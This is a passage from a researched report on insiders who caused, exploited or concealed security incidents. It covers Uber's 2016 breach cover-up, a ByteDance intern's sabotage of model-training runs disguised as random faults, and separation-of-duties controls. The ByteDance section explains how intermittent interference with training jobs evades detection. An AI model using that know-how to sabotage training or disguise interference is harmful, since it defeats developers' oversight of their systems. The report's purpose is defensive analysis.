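| Craig Clark, lawyer reporting to Sullivan | That hackers had taken data and that the agreement misstated this |
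| In-house lawyer managing the FTC inquiry | That there had been an incident, according to the defence |
| Travis Kalanick, chief executive until 2017 | That the hackers had signed; the defence says he also approved the payment |
| Uber's general counsel | Nothing from Sullivan, who told colleagues otherwise |
| Dara Khosrowshahi, chief executive from autumn 2017 | That there had been a hack, but at first not its size or the sum paid |
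| FTC | Nothing until November 2017 |

Sullivan told one of his managers, "This can't get out," and wrote in the log that he was dealing directly with the "A Team", Uber's name for the senior executives who reported to Kalanick. McKeown recounts that Sullivan meanwhile approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's private data on Amazon's servers was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it was not.

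Sullivan told the new chief executive, Khosrowshahi, about the hack but falsely said that nobody had downloaded any data. He also misstated when Uber had paid and left out the amount. This is especially damaging to his defence, because he had little reason to mislead a new boss a year later if he sincerely believed that Uber had handled a bug report properly.

Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach. Clark lost his job too, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Uber's Former Security Chief Convicted of 2016 Data Breach Cover-Up*. The FTC had already accepted a settlement with Uber without knowing about the second breach. It withdrew its acceptance, rewrote its complaint and prepared a new settlement that gave Uber more reporting duties. Uber also paid $148 million to settle with the 50 states.

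### The verdict and sentence

On 5 October 2022 the jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing a proceeding before a federal agency, which carries up to five years in prison, and misprision of a felony, which carries up to three. Misprision means knowing that somebody has committed a serious crime, failing to report it and taking an active step to hide it. Prosecutors had dropped three wire fraud counts before the trial.

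Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, according to KTVU's *Former Uber exec sentenced for covering up data breach* (2023). On 4 May 2023, Judge William Orrick instead sentenced Sullivan to three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine.

### Could Uber authorise the access afterwards?

The misprision charge depended on the hackers having committed a felony. Under the American computer crime law that prosecutors relied on, they had done so only if they entered Uber's systems "without authorization". Nobody claimed that they had permission in October, but Sullivan argued that the agreement authorized them retroactively, so there was no longer a felony for him to conceal.

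McKeown rejected this because the statute makes it a crime when someone "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the present tense means the person must have permission at the moment of entry. She did not decide whether a bug bounty programme can authorise researchers in advance.

She also considered what would follow if Sullivan were right that a company could grant permission retroactively. The company could presumably withdraw permission retroactively too, so honest researchers who had relied on the rules in force when they did their work might later find that they had committed a crime. Criminals could also steal data, demand a ransom and insist that the victim rewrite its bounty terms to make the theft legal.

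Sullivan's fallback argument was that he at least believed the agreement made the access lawful. But by his own account, he thought the hackers' conduct was unauthorised when it happened. McKeown reasoned that an agreement meant to cure the problem would have described the incident accurately, and this one omitted the download. A year later, in his email to Khosrowshahi, Sullivan still called the hackers "unauthorized". As a prosecutor, he had signed a plea agreement in a hacking case that gave the maximum sentence as five years, so he could hardly claim not to know that hacking was a serious crime.

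He challenged his obstruction conviction by arguing that the trial judge should have told the jury it must find a "nexus", or close link, between his conduct and the FTC's inquiry. The appeal court held that the standard instructions already implied this requirement, because there was only one inquiry and he knew about it. He also argued that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything. The court did not settle that question. Neither he nor the government disputed that Uber had such a duty, and the law punishes a person who wilfully causes another to break one. His conviction stood even though he had told Kalanick about the breach.

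Sullivan then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The government agreed that the law requires a link but argued that his case did not properly raise the issue, according to MLex's *US DOJ opposes high court review of Uber security officer's conviction* (2026). The Court refused on 29 June 2026 (*Order List*, 2026), which leaves the conviction in place but does not endorse the appeal court's reasoning.

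### The case for Sullivan

Sullivan's lawyers say he was trying to protect Uber's users. His team identified the hackers and got them to delete the data, and the lawyers maintain that none of it spread. They quote Orrick as calling the response "a very successful effort" at the sentencing, and as saying that the payment and agreement helped "to solve the problem" and were not a cover-up.

Four months earlier, the same judge had ruled that jurors could reasonably infer that the payment was meant to keep the breach from the public and so from the FTC. That ruling is compatible with the view he gave at sentencing, because it concerned what a jury was entitled to find, not what he himself believed. The payment could also have served both to hide the breach and to contain it. But the hackers could still have deleted the data if Uber had told the FTC about them, so containing the breach does not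 explain Uber's silence.

The legal advice is harder to dismiss. Clark testified that he had told the team they could properly treat the incident as a bounty if they secured the data, made sure it had gone no further and obtained a non-disclosure agreement. He believed they had met those conditions. Swaminathan and colleagues add that Uber's legal department decided which incidents to disclose, and that Sullivan's security role was outside that department. But Sullivan had less reason to rely on Clark's advice than a security officer without legal training would have had. He had also been Uber's deputy general counsel since August 2016, and Clark, who worked for him, had been asked to find a way to reach a particular answer. Clark had also objected to the false sentence, and Sullivan overruled him.

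His lawyers also argue that prosecutors never showed that he lied to the FTC. Nobody disputes that his testimony of 4 November was honest, since he gave it before he heard from the hackers. The prosecution objected to what he did afterwards, including approving statements on encryption.

Sullivan was probably the first security executive to face criminal charges for mishandling a breach, and the case divided his peers, according to Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023). Some worried that one officer could be held criminally responsible for a company's decision. Kalanick and at least two lawyers had known of the incident, but only Sullivan stood trial. Uber avoided prosecution by accepting responsibility for its staff's concealment and agreeing to supply evidence and witnesses against him.

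That division of blame does look unfair. The case is weaker as a warning to security officers in general, because few of them will have testified to a regulator days before learning of a breach, insisted on a false sentence in a contract and then misled a new chief executive. An officer who gives the general counsel an accurate account and lets the legal department decide is much safer. The main danger is for an officer who does this only by word of mouth and later cannot prove who made the decision.

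### One office did four jobs

Sullivan's office contained the breach, decided what to call it and arranged the payment, and he helped to shape what the regulator learned. Containment was properly its job. How responders classify an event often determines what happens next. Lawyers have to consider whom to notify if it is called a breach, whereas a bug report is closed once engineers fix the flaw. Laws that require AI developers to report incidents will be open to the same abuse wherever the developer's own responders choose the label.

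Better evidence would not have prevented this. Liles altered a ransom email and Sharp shortened his employer's log retention, but Uber's response log was detailed and accurate enough for prosecutors to use at trial. Nobody outside the company knew it existed or had reason to ask for it.

Adding more people would not have been enough either. If Kalanick approved the payment, as the defence says, two senior people had agreed to it, but both would have suffered if the breach became public. Clark could object to the wording but could not overrule his manager. The person classifying the incident needed to see the response log and report to someone other than Sullivan, ideally the general counsel, to act as a check.

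Even that might have failed. If the lawyer managing the FTC inquiry knew what had happened, as the defence's account suggests, someone outside the security team who dealt directly with the regulator also stayed silent. It is unclear how much the lawyer was told, and an incident described as a bug bounty may not have seemed worth reporting.

An automatic rule would have depended less on anyone's courage. Uber could have required the general counsel to review every bounty above the usual $10,000 and every report in which the finder had downloaded personal data. Sullivan could have evaded the second requirement by denying the download, as the agreement did, but a $100,000 payment would have been hard to disguise. According to Swaminathan and colleagues, the payment eventually came to light when Uber was investigating Kalanick in 2017 over something else.

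## ByteDance, 2024: an intern was accused of sabotaging model training

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, for interfering with its AI training. Tian now admits to stopping or stalling another intern's programs, but denies much of what former colleagues accuse him of. ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). A Beijing court awarded it 500,000 yuan, and the company has appealed.

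Tian allegedly made sabotage look like a malfunction rather than an outside attack. Nobody claims that Tian invented an intruder or sent a ransom demand, as Sharp and Rhyne did. ByteDance's engineers thought something was wrong with their machines or their code, and former colleagues say Tian attended the meetings held to find the fault.

### What ByteDance alleged and what the court awarded

After rumours spread on Chinese social media, ByteDance made its first statement on its news platform, Toutiao, without naming Tian. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, reported that ByteDance had dismissed him in August and told his university. According to a translation published by the technology site Futurism, ByteDance accused him of having "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project.

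In an internal notice of 5 November, ByteDance said the intern had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources (Xu, 2024, *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*). The Haidian District People's Court accepted the company's lawsuit on 25 November. Besides the 8 million yuan, ByteDance sought a public apology and 20,000 yuan for expenses.

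In *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*, Chen cites an unnamed insider who said the company sued because Tian repeatedly denied wrongdoing. A ByteDance insider also told 申妈的朋友圈, a Chinese business blog, that Tian had blamed another intern and complained to the police about false rumours. Both claims come from the company's side, and no named person has confirmed them.

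The court ordered Tian to pay the 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the 8 million yuan damages claim and the demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除员工估值2亿美元，“被投毒方陈述”流出* (2026). Bloomberg, which saw the ruling, reported that he also forfeited his wages, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years' pay plus some of ByteDance's legal costs, so it may already include the forfeited wages. He called the award fair. The appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

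Published reports do not give the court's reasons for rejecting the larger claim. The court may have doubted the size of the loss or that Tian caused it, or it may have thought that only the contract applied. The award is therefore weak evidence of how much damage he did.

### How a training run works

To train a model, engineers usually start with random weights and feed the model examples in small batches. After each batch, the software calculates the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's output was, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. A large run repeats this many thousands of times, and engineers watch the loss fall over days or weeks.

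A training run may use hundreds of GPUs, the processors that do most of the calculation. Often, each GPU works on its own part of the batch, and the GPUs combine their results before the next step. One slow GPU can therefore delay the rest, and one that returns wrong numbers can corrupt the model's weights on all of them.

Machines fail often enough that the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and whatever else it needs to resume. After a crash, engineers restart from the latest checkpoint and lose only the work done since. But if something has been corrupting the weights unnoticed for a week, the recent checkpoints are corrupt too. The engineers then have to work out when the corruption began and hope they kept a checkpoint from before it.

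Several projects usually share a computing cluster, and often the same software and files. One person's change to a shared file can break another team's run, even if that team has not changed its own code.

Two training runs of the same code seldom give identical results, even when nobody has tampered with them. The software may shuffle the examples differently, and GPUs may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The effects are usually small, but some runs become unstable for no obvious reason, and engineers rarely suspect sabotage when this happens.

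A saboteur can exploit this by interfering with only some runs. Suppose the interference ruins one run in four. An engineer who changes a setting and then gets a good run had a 75 per cent chance of getting one anyway. Even five good runs in a row would happen about 24 per cent of the time with the sabotage still in place, and each run could tie up hundreds of GPUs for hours.

### How colleagues say they found the tampering

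The most detailed account is a document that former colleagues released in October 2026. They say the trouble started in March 2024 with LlamaGen, an image-generation project that used no more than 100 GPUs. Training kept stalling until a LlamaGen author downloaded a fresh copy of a component, according to 快科技's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义* (2026). The team later found that somebody had altered the copy in a shared folder.

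In April ByteDance began to move GPUs to Goku, a larger project to generate video. Goku's loss would suddenly jump, or a run would quit, although the same code worked at other times. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns looking for the cause.

The fresh download had been a good clue. If a run fails with the shared copy of a file but works with a new one, the two copies probably differ, and engineers can confirm this in seconds by comparing their hashes (short values computed from a file's contents). But a faulty transfer or careless update can also damage a file, and once LlamaGen was running again, its team had little reason to investigate further.

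The colleagues say that on 30 July someone noticed by chance that the standard training software on one machine contained changes that did not look like normal development. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. The next day the team found many files in Tian's personal folder that seemed designed to disrupt training. The colleagues allege that some of these files also hid the changes they made, so that the failures looked random.

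Those records alone would not have disproved the claim that another intern was responsible, because someone else could have used Tian's account or could have written to his folder on a shared cluster. Tian's later admission removes most of that doubt, but only for the interference he admits.

Investigators may also identify who made a change without learning whether that person meant harm. A Beijing engineer surnamed Wang deleted 89 terabytes of his company's AI data in September 2024 and said he had thought nobody needed it. Prosecutors found messages in which he had promised to let an acquaintance use the company's computing power, and concluded that he was making room for the acquaintance's models. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reported that a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and that his appeal failed. ByteDance's case against Tian is civil, and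 there seems to be no public report of criminal charges.

### Five interruptions or four months of sabotage

Tian gave his first full account on the podcast elsewhere别处发生, recorded in July 2026 and released that October. He said a new intern had been taking other people's computing resources and stopping their programs, and that the team's leader had not dealt with complaints. Tian used GPT to help write a program that would make the intern's jobs stop or hang, so that the cluster would take back the GPUs. He said he did this by hand about five times in ten days. He called it a crude sort of justice and admitted it was wrong.

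He denies that he wanted GPUs for himself. That is compatible with the motive ByteDance gave, discontent with how the team allocated resources, because he says he was angry about one intern taking too much.

The interviewer asked Tian whether his conduct was much like the other intern's. Tian said it was different because the other intern had administrator rights and acted more openly, according to 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026). That concession is damaging because someone whose job is stopped secretly may spend days looking for a bug that does not exist, instead of restarting the job and complaining as they could if it were stopped openly.

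| Account | Period of interference | Work affected |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's notice, November 2024 | June to July 2024 | A research project |
| Tian, October 2026 | About five times in ten days | One intern's experiments |
| Former colleagues, October 2026 | March to July 2024 | LlamaGen, then Goku |

The colleagues made their allegations under their own names. 凤凰网科技 checked three of the colleagues and found that two were joint first authors on Goku. They were therefore well placed to know what happened, but they were also the injured party, and 快科技 cautions that nobody has tested their claims. Tian also has reason to minimise the affair, because he has since founded a company and raised nearly $30 million.

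Tian's version probably understates the disruption. He says he apologised to everyone at a large company meeting and accepts that he wasted people's time, which would be strange if he had only interrupted one intern five times. The colleagues' version may overstate the disruption, because a team that has found a saboteur may be tempted to blame him for every unexplained failure, and a new project on the scale of Goku would have had some failures that he didn't cause. ByteDance's notice covers only June and July. To settle the matter, investigators would need to match each failed run to a change on one of the machines it used.

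### How large was the loss?

The largest figures came only from anonymous social media posts in October 2024, which claimed that the sabotage had involved more than 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called both claims "seriously exaggerated". The headline of Rogelberg's article gives a loss of $10 million as fact, but in the text she attributes it to the posts.

ByteDance later sued for about a ninth of that. The lawsuit is better evidence of the loss than the press statement, because ByteDance had an incentive to downplay the loss in public and to claim as much as it could prove in court. Legal experts cited by the technology site TechNode thought the sum was in line with direct losses such as wasted computing power. The sum may not reflect months of delay, which are harder to price.

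Most of the difference could come from the number of GPUs. At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, running 8,000 GPUs for 30 days would cost about $11.5 million, and running 100 would cost $144,000.

ByteDance also denied that the interference had affected its commercial projects, online business or large models. This could be true even if the damage to research was severe. Mo and Goh of Reuters reported that the lawsuit concerned an attack on the infrastructure for training large language models, but the projects the colleagues name generate images and video. The colleagues consider Goku strategically important, but that does not mean any customer was using it. Even an anonymous commenter quoted by Futurism, who claimed that the team had lost several months of research, agreed that the product line was not directly affected.

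### Was Tian in the meetings?

Rogelberg reported posts in 2024 alleging that the intern had sat in meetings about the problem while "pretending to be clueless". This claim began as an anonymous rumour. ByteDance did not mention it in its public statement, and it does not appear in press reports of the internal notice.

The claim that the intern regularly took part in discussions and meetings about the fault is better supported now that named colleagues have repeated it. 花儿街参考, a Chinese business commentary account, adds that they trusted him, kept him in the group chat for troubleshooting and saw him at the daily meetings. That is plausible, since he was by his own account the longest-serving intern in the group. No court is known to have ruled on the claim, and his apology at a later meeting does not confirm that he attended the earlier ones.

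The further claim that he used what he heard to adjust the sabotage is much weaker. He could have learned which machines his colleagues would check next and which explanations they had ruled out, but the published accounts of the colleagues' document do not describe a change he made in response to a particular meeting. Investigators could look for such a change by comparing dated copies of his files with the meeting notes. They would need copies from backups, because the colleagues say his scripts could falsify a file's modification time.

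### Who should attend fault-finding meetings

ByteDance's engineers did not know that there was a culprit, so they had no reason to keep anyone out of the investigation. A rule about who may investigate a security breach would not have helped, because nobody had declared a breach. Ubiquiti, by contrast, knew that somebody had taken its data when it put Sharp on the response team.

Closing such meetings to people with access to the cluster would also exclude those most likely to find the bug, and in most cases the cause is a bug. A team can instead keep the meeting open and ask someone outside the project to check separately for tampering. That person would compare the software and shared files on the failing machines with approved copies, look at who had logged in, and report to a manager without telling the people in the meeting. If the check were routine for any fault that lasted more than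 a few days, it would not imply suspicion of anyone.

The check would have taken little time compared with months of debugging. By the colleagues' account, once the team had found the altered software, it needed only about a day to find the files in Tian's folder. But the check would work only if an evidence custodian outside the project held the approved copies and the login records.

If the check finds an unexplained change, the manager should preserve the evidence before questioning anyone. According to the colleagues' chronology, the team leader asked Tian why he had logged in to the machine, and the team found the files in his folder only afterwards. DoNews, a Chinese technology site, reported that Tian told the podcast the company quickly withdrew his access once it discovered him. If he still had access when the team leader questioned him, he had a chance to delete the files.

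## What the cases share and where they differ

Four of the six insiders had a formal role in responding to an incident they had caused, exploited or concealed. Only Martino seems to have made money from it.

| Insider and organisation | Access held | Role in the response | Disguise | Money sought and obtained | What exposed the person | Time to charge or dismissal | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
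| Sharp, Ubiquiti | Cloud administrator; shared GitHub account | Member of the response team | Invented a hacker | Sought about $1.9 million; got nothing | VPN failure that revealed his home IP address; PayPal records | Lost his job within four months; arrested after about a year | Pleaded guilty; six years in prison |
| Liles, Oxford Biomedica | IT security analyst; read directors' email | Investigated with colleagues and police | Impersonated the real attacker | Sought a £300,000 ransom; got nothing | Access to directors' email, traced to his home | Arrested the same year | Pleaded guilty; three years and seven months in prison |
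| Rhyne, New Jersey company | Infrastructure engineer; password to a domain administrator account | None known | Invented an intruder | Sought about $750,000; got nothing | Connections from his own laptop; a reused password | Arrested after nine months | Pleaded guilty; 32 months in prison |
| Martino, DigitalMint | Clients' insurance details and negotiating positions | Ransom negotiator | Hid his collusion with real attackers | Clients paid $75.25 million; he made millions from this and his own attacks | Federal investigation | Dismissed about two years after the first leak | Pleaded guilty; 70 months in prison |
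| Sullivan, Uber | Chief security officer | Led the response | Recorded a real theft as a bug bounty | Sought nothing for himself; Uber paid the hackers $100,000 | Inquiry into Travis Kalanick over another matter | Dismissed after about a year | Convicted by a jury and lost his appeal; three years' probation |
| Tian, ByteDance | Shared computing cluster | Allegedly attended fault-finding meetings | Allegedly made sabotage look like a malfunction | None | Colleague who noticed altered software; login records | Dismissed two to five months after it began, depending on the account | Ordered to pay 500,000 yuan in a civil case; ByteDance has appealed |

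### Where each deception lay

Sharp and Rhyne each invented an attacker, Liles impersonated a real one, and Martino secretly worked with real ones. Sullivan passed off criminals as researchers. According to his former colleagues, Tian did not need an attacker to blame, because engineers whose machines often fail will look for a fault before they suspect sabotage.

The type of disguise largely determined which evidence could expose it. Technical records led back to Sharp and Rhyne. At Oxford Biomedica they would have led to a real outsider, and the deception was in the correspondence.

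A prosecutor in the Uber case told the appeal court that the bounty programme's rules excluded using an Amazon key to download data, which is what the hackers had done, Courthouse News reported. Anyone who knew about the download and checked those rules could have questioned the payment. The saved copies of Martino's negotiations, by contrast, were complete and genuine, and he did the damage in a chat that his employer never saw.

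### Which schemes paid

Sharp, Liles and Rhyne all failed to collect a ransom, but three failures are weak evidence that staged attacks don't pay. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study by the American telecoms company, found that 69 per cent of victims of real ransomware did not pay. If each of the three employers had been that likely to refuse, all three would have refused about one time in three. The demands were also high. Rhyne asked for more than five times the median ransom paid in Verizon's data, which was $139,875.

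Refusing to pay also makes a case more likely to become public, because the victim then has good reason to call the police and keep investigating, while a victim who pays and hears no more may stop. If an employer paid an insider and still blames a foreign gang, researchers won't know there is a case to study.

Martino's clients faced real criminals who could unlock their files, so unlike the other three, he did not have to persuade anyone to pay an impostor.

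### What exposed them

As far as the public record shows, no control designed to detect dishonest insiders caught any of the six. Oxford Biomedica came closest, since somebody noticed the unauthorised access to directors' email. A ByteDance engineer reportedly found the altered software by chance. Rhyne's employer traced him through its own investigation, but only after he had announced the attack.

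Much of the remaining evidence came from the offenders' mistakes. Sharp, Liles and Rhyne all connected from home, and investigators linked those connections to them. Such mistakes help investigators only if somebody has recorded them. Sharp's VPN failure would not have exposed him if no log had kept the IP address it revealed.

Outsiders were decisive in Martino's case, because DigitalMint learned of the investigation from the Justice Department. They also mattered in two other cases. PayPal held records that Sharp could not alter at Ubiquiti, and the police recovered data that Liles had wiped at Oxford Biomedica. Uber's concealment ended after a change of chief executive and an inquiry into something else, and a company cannot rely on either to expose a dishonest responder.

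### How far divided duties would have helped

The Ubiquiti case best supports separation of duties. Sharp could shorten how long the logs were kept and then join the team that needed them, so a copy held by someone else would have removed much of his advantage. At the New Jersey company, requiring a second approval to delete administrator accounts would have hindered Rhyne, although this is a rule for everyday administration rather than incident response.

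Separation of duties would probably have helped less in the next three cases. A separately held copy of the ransom demand might have exposed Liles sooner, but Oxford Biomedica never paid him anyway. ByteDance would have needed to check for tampering before anyone suspected it. At Uber, a second person would have helped only if they neither reported to Sullivan nor shared his interest in keeping the breach quiet.

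Separation of duties would have helped least at DigitalMint, even though Martino's clients paid criminals far more than the other victims did. An evidence custodian would only have preserved a record that was already genuine, and a second approver would have found nothing wrong with the payment. Withholding the client's limit from Martino would have left him with less to sell but would not have stopped him.

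These judgements are about what might have happened. To test them properly, researchers would need to compare organisations that divide these duties with similar ones that don't, and six cases of misconduct do not provide that comparison.

### How common insider attacks are

Nobody publishes a count of staged attacks. The best recent figures on insiders are in Verizon's report, which covers 22,625 confirmed breaches in the year to October 2025. Insiders were involved in 12 per cent of the breaches, down from 18 per cent a year earlier, but most of those insiders had made a mistake, such as sending a file to the wrong person.

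Deliberate misuse of access accounted for 766 breaches, or 3.4 per cent of the total. In 60 per cent of these cases the motive was convenience rather than harm, as when an employee emails company files to a personal account to work from home. A third had a financial motive, which suggests about 250 breaches, or roughly 1 per cent of the total. Verizon's typical example is someone who takes data to a new employer or uses it to start a rival business, not someone who poses as a hacker.

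The fall from 18 to 12 per cent does not show that employees have become more honest. Verizon relies on the cases its contributors supply, and it acknowledges that ransomware may be overrepresented. If contributors send in more ransomware cases, the insiders' share falls even when the number of insider cases stays the same.

Verizon's definitions also put the six cases in different categories. Verizon counts current employees, contractors and interns as internal, suppliers and other business partners separately, and former employees as external. A breach requires confirmed disclosure of data to someone unauthorised. Sharp's theft would therefore count as an internal breach, and Liles's reading of directors' email probably would too. Martino would count as a partner. Rhyne's lockout and Tian's interference would be security incidents but not breaches, since neither man is known to have disclosed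 data. Uber's breach would be external, and Sullivan's part in hiding it would not appear.

A successfully staged attack would be miscounted as external. If Ubiquiti had believed Sharp's story of an outside hacker, its breach would have been among the 88 per cent that Verizon attributes to outsiders. If one in a thousand of those breaches were staged, that would be about 20 cases in a year of Verizon's data, too few to noticeably change the published percentages.

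Verizon also depends on responders for much of its information, and DigitalMint is one of the contributors to the 2026 report. There is no evidence that DigitalMint supplied false data, and Martino's crimes took place before the period the report covers. But a negotiation he corrupted would presumably have looked like any other ransomware case in his employer's files.

### What the CERT research can answer

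The CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has collected cases of malicious insiders since 2001. Its research describes how insiders behave in more detail than Verizon's does, but it does not estimate how common they are. Schneier (2005), in *Insider Threats*, made this point about an early CERT study of 49 attacks. The collection had grown to more than 1,500 cases by the time of the institute's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Sixth Edition*, but it includes only known offenders, so its size does not show how many people offended.

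CERT's rules for including a case are narrow. An earlier version of its database included only people found guilty in American courts, according to CERT's *Appendix D. Insider Threat Database Structure*. The statistics in the Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) cover publicly known domestic cases of fraud, sabotage, theft of intellectual property or misuse, mostly from federal criminal courts, and exclude cases that were dismissed or settled out of court.

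Sharp and Rhyne would meet those criteria, and Martino probably would. Liles and Tian would not, because their cases were in Britain and China. Sullivan's crimes, obstructing a regulator and concealing a felony, do not fit neatly into any of the four categories.

### Why surveys give much higher figures

Survey researchers usually ask whether an organisation had any insider incident, so their figures are much higher. In an American survey reproduced in the Software Engineering Institute's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022), the share ranged from 34 to 55 per cent between 2004 and 2018. Gurucul's *2026 Insider Risk Report* puts it at 90 per cent over the past twelve months. Gurucul sells insider-detection tools and benefits from a high number, but its figure could be accurate and still compatible with Verizon's, because in a company with thousands of employees somebody will probably mishandle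 a file within a year.

Definitions account for some of the difference too. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, includes harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly". The Ponemon Institute and DTEX, a security company, also include credential theft. They attribute 53 per cent of insider incidents to negligent employees, 27 per cent to malicious insiders and 20 per cent to credential theft, according to figures summarised by the software vendor Swif. They therefore count an outsider's theft of an employee's password as an insider incident, whereas Verizon counts it as an external breach.

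### The cases nobody sees

Researchers can study only the insiders whom somebody detected. The Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threat Incidents Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019) acknowledges this limit in CERT's collection and adds that most of its cases led to legal action. The collection therefore misses many insiders whose employers dismissed them quietly.

Careless offenders are therefore likely to be overrepresented. Suppose 50 careless and 50 careful insiders stage attacks, and investigators catch 80 per cent of the careless ones and 10 per cent of the careful ones. They catch 45 people, of whom 40 are careless. Anyone who studied those 45 would conclude that nearly nine in ten such insiders are careless, and would not know that another 55 had escaped. The percentages are invented, but any large gap in detection rates would skew the sample in the same way.

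Sharp, Liles and Rhyne all left traces at home, but that may not mean much. Perhaps most people who stage attacks make such mistakes, since it is hard to keep a false story consistent across many records. Or perhaps those who connect from home are more likely to be caught. The six cases can't show which explanation is right or how often staged attacks succeed.

To estimate how often insiders succeed in disguising sabotage as an external attack, researchers would have to reinvestigate a random sample of breaches already attributed to outsiders. Few victims would welcome this, and many of the logs would already have been deleted.

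The uncertainty gives some support to preventive controls, because a company that relies on offenders' mistakes may never catch a careful insider. Requiring a second person's approval can stop even a careful insider from acting, but the insider will also know the rule and may get around it, for instance by recruiting the approver.

### Mistaking an outsider for an employee

An investigator who has read about Sharp may be too quick to blame the owner of an account used in an attack. Outsiders often use employees' accounts.

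Verizon found that credential abuse was the first way in for 13 per cent of breaches, excluding those involving errors or insider misuse. That is about 2,600 breaches, compared with roughly 250 in which an insider misused access for money. As a rough estimate, then, when someone uses an employee's account to steal for profit, an outsider is about ten times as likely to be responsible as the employee. Evidence that is ten times as likely if the employee is guilty as if an outsider is would only make the two explanations equally probable.

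The odds vary from case to case. Some dishonest insiders use other people's accounts, and any who fooled investigators were counted as outsiders. Still, the calculation shows why one suspicious login is not enough evidence against an employee. Even a connection from an employee's home can mislead, because malware on a home computer can relay an outsider's traffic. The evidence against Sharp and Rhyne was persuasive because several records, held in different places, pointed to the same person.

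Some cases involve both an employee and an outsider. Criminals now recruit employees through Telegram and hacking forums, and some pay referral bonuses, according to ITPro's *The easiest way into a company isn't always through a vulnerability anymore*. If an employee sells a password and an outsider uses it, the logs may look the same as if the outsider had stolen it. The employee can then pose as another victim. Investigators would probably need evidence of the sale, such as messages or a payment, to tell the difference.

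In other cases, the employee named in the company's files has never worked there. North Korean IT workers have used stolen identities to get remote jobs at foreign companies, and Verizon estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that there are a few thousand such workers. If one of them stole data, investigators could correctly trace the theft to an employee's account and then accuse the person whose identity was stolen.

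A wrongly suspected employee may have little chance to respond. Companies often suspend a suspect's access, which is sensible if the person is guilty but cuts an innocent person off from the logs that might clear them. If the investigators who made the accusation also control those logs, the employee has to trust them to look for evidence against their own accusation.

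## How to divide duties during an incident

An evidence custodian who is neither the accuser nor the investigator should hold the logs. This helps protect an innocent employee under suspicion, and it helps protect the company if the investigator turns out to be the thief. The organisation must also decide who commands the response, talks to the attacker, approves any payment and informs the regulator, and which of these jobs one person may combine.

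### Where the principle comes from

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included a version of separation of duties, which they called separation of privilege, among the design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people can hold the keys, so one dishonest person can't open it alone. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people give the right command. They also pointed out that a clever attacker may be able to undo a computer's own record of the tampering, as Sharp tried to do at Ubiquiti in 2020.

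David Clark and David Wilson applied separation of duties to business in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). In their example of a purchase, one employee places the order, another records the delivery, a third records the invoice and a fourth authorises payment. An employee who could do all four could pay a fictitious company for goods that never arrived. Clark and Wilson also wanted every transaction recorded in a log that users could add to but not change. They accepted that employees who conspired could defeat the system, and suggested choosing the participants at random so that conspirators could not count on working together.

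Clark and Wilson had routine transactions in mind, where everyone knows the steps in advance, but incidents are less predictable. An engineer who joins in the morning to restart a server may be reading the attacker's messages by evening, without anyone having decided that one person should do both.

### What current standards require

The most detailed American rules are in SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls published by NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Federal agencies must use it, and many other organisations choose to. It requires each organisation to draw up its own list of duties that need separating and to set people's access to systems accordingly. It gives one specific example, that the security staff who control access should not also administer the audit functions (the logging of who did what), both of which Sharp could do at Ubiquiti.

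The Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties* suggests that different people handle development, testing, administration, physical security, IT security and provisioning (setting up accounts and equipment). Separating physical security keeps door records out of reach of an engineer like Rhyne. But the list does not cover who commands an incident or negotiates with an extortionist. Tarleton State University's *AC-5*, named after the NIST control it applies, requires separation of duties only for high-impact systems. It also tells system owners to keep a list of everyone with administrative access and review it regularly.

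NIST offers two-person authorisation, which it calls "dual authorization", as an optional safeguard for commands that an organisation considers dangerous enough to need it. It advises organisations to consider rotating the approvers to make collusion harder.

Optional protections for logs include writing them to media that nobody can overwrite, storing them on a separate machine, letting only a few administrators manage logging, and requiring two people to approve moving or deleting records. NIST explains that administrators who are being audited may otherwise interfere with the audit.

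Even so, the two-person rule for deletion might not have stopped Sharp, because he changed only the log retention setting. NIST counts log settings as audit information that organisations must protect from unauthorised changes, but cloud administrators are normally authorised to change them. To stop him, Ubiquiti would have needed to apply the rule to that setting as well.

The NIST guide on incident response (Nelson et al.) mentions separation of duties only once, as a general principle for access permissions, and does not explain how to apply it among responders. The incident lead usually safeguards the response records. This is convenient, but the records show what the lead decided and when, so a lead with something to hide has a strong reason to change them.

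CERT's *Common Sense Guide* comes closest to addressing this problem. It has long recommended separation of duties, and its 2009 edition advised organisations to minimise the chance that the culprit joins the response team or learns of its progress. This is good advice but hard to follow, because a company that has just discovered a staged attack usually believes the culprit is an outsider.

### Which duties to keep apart

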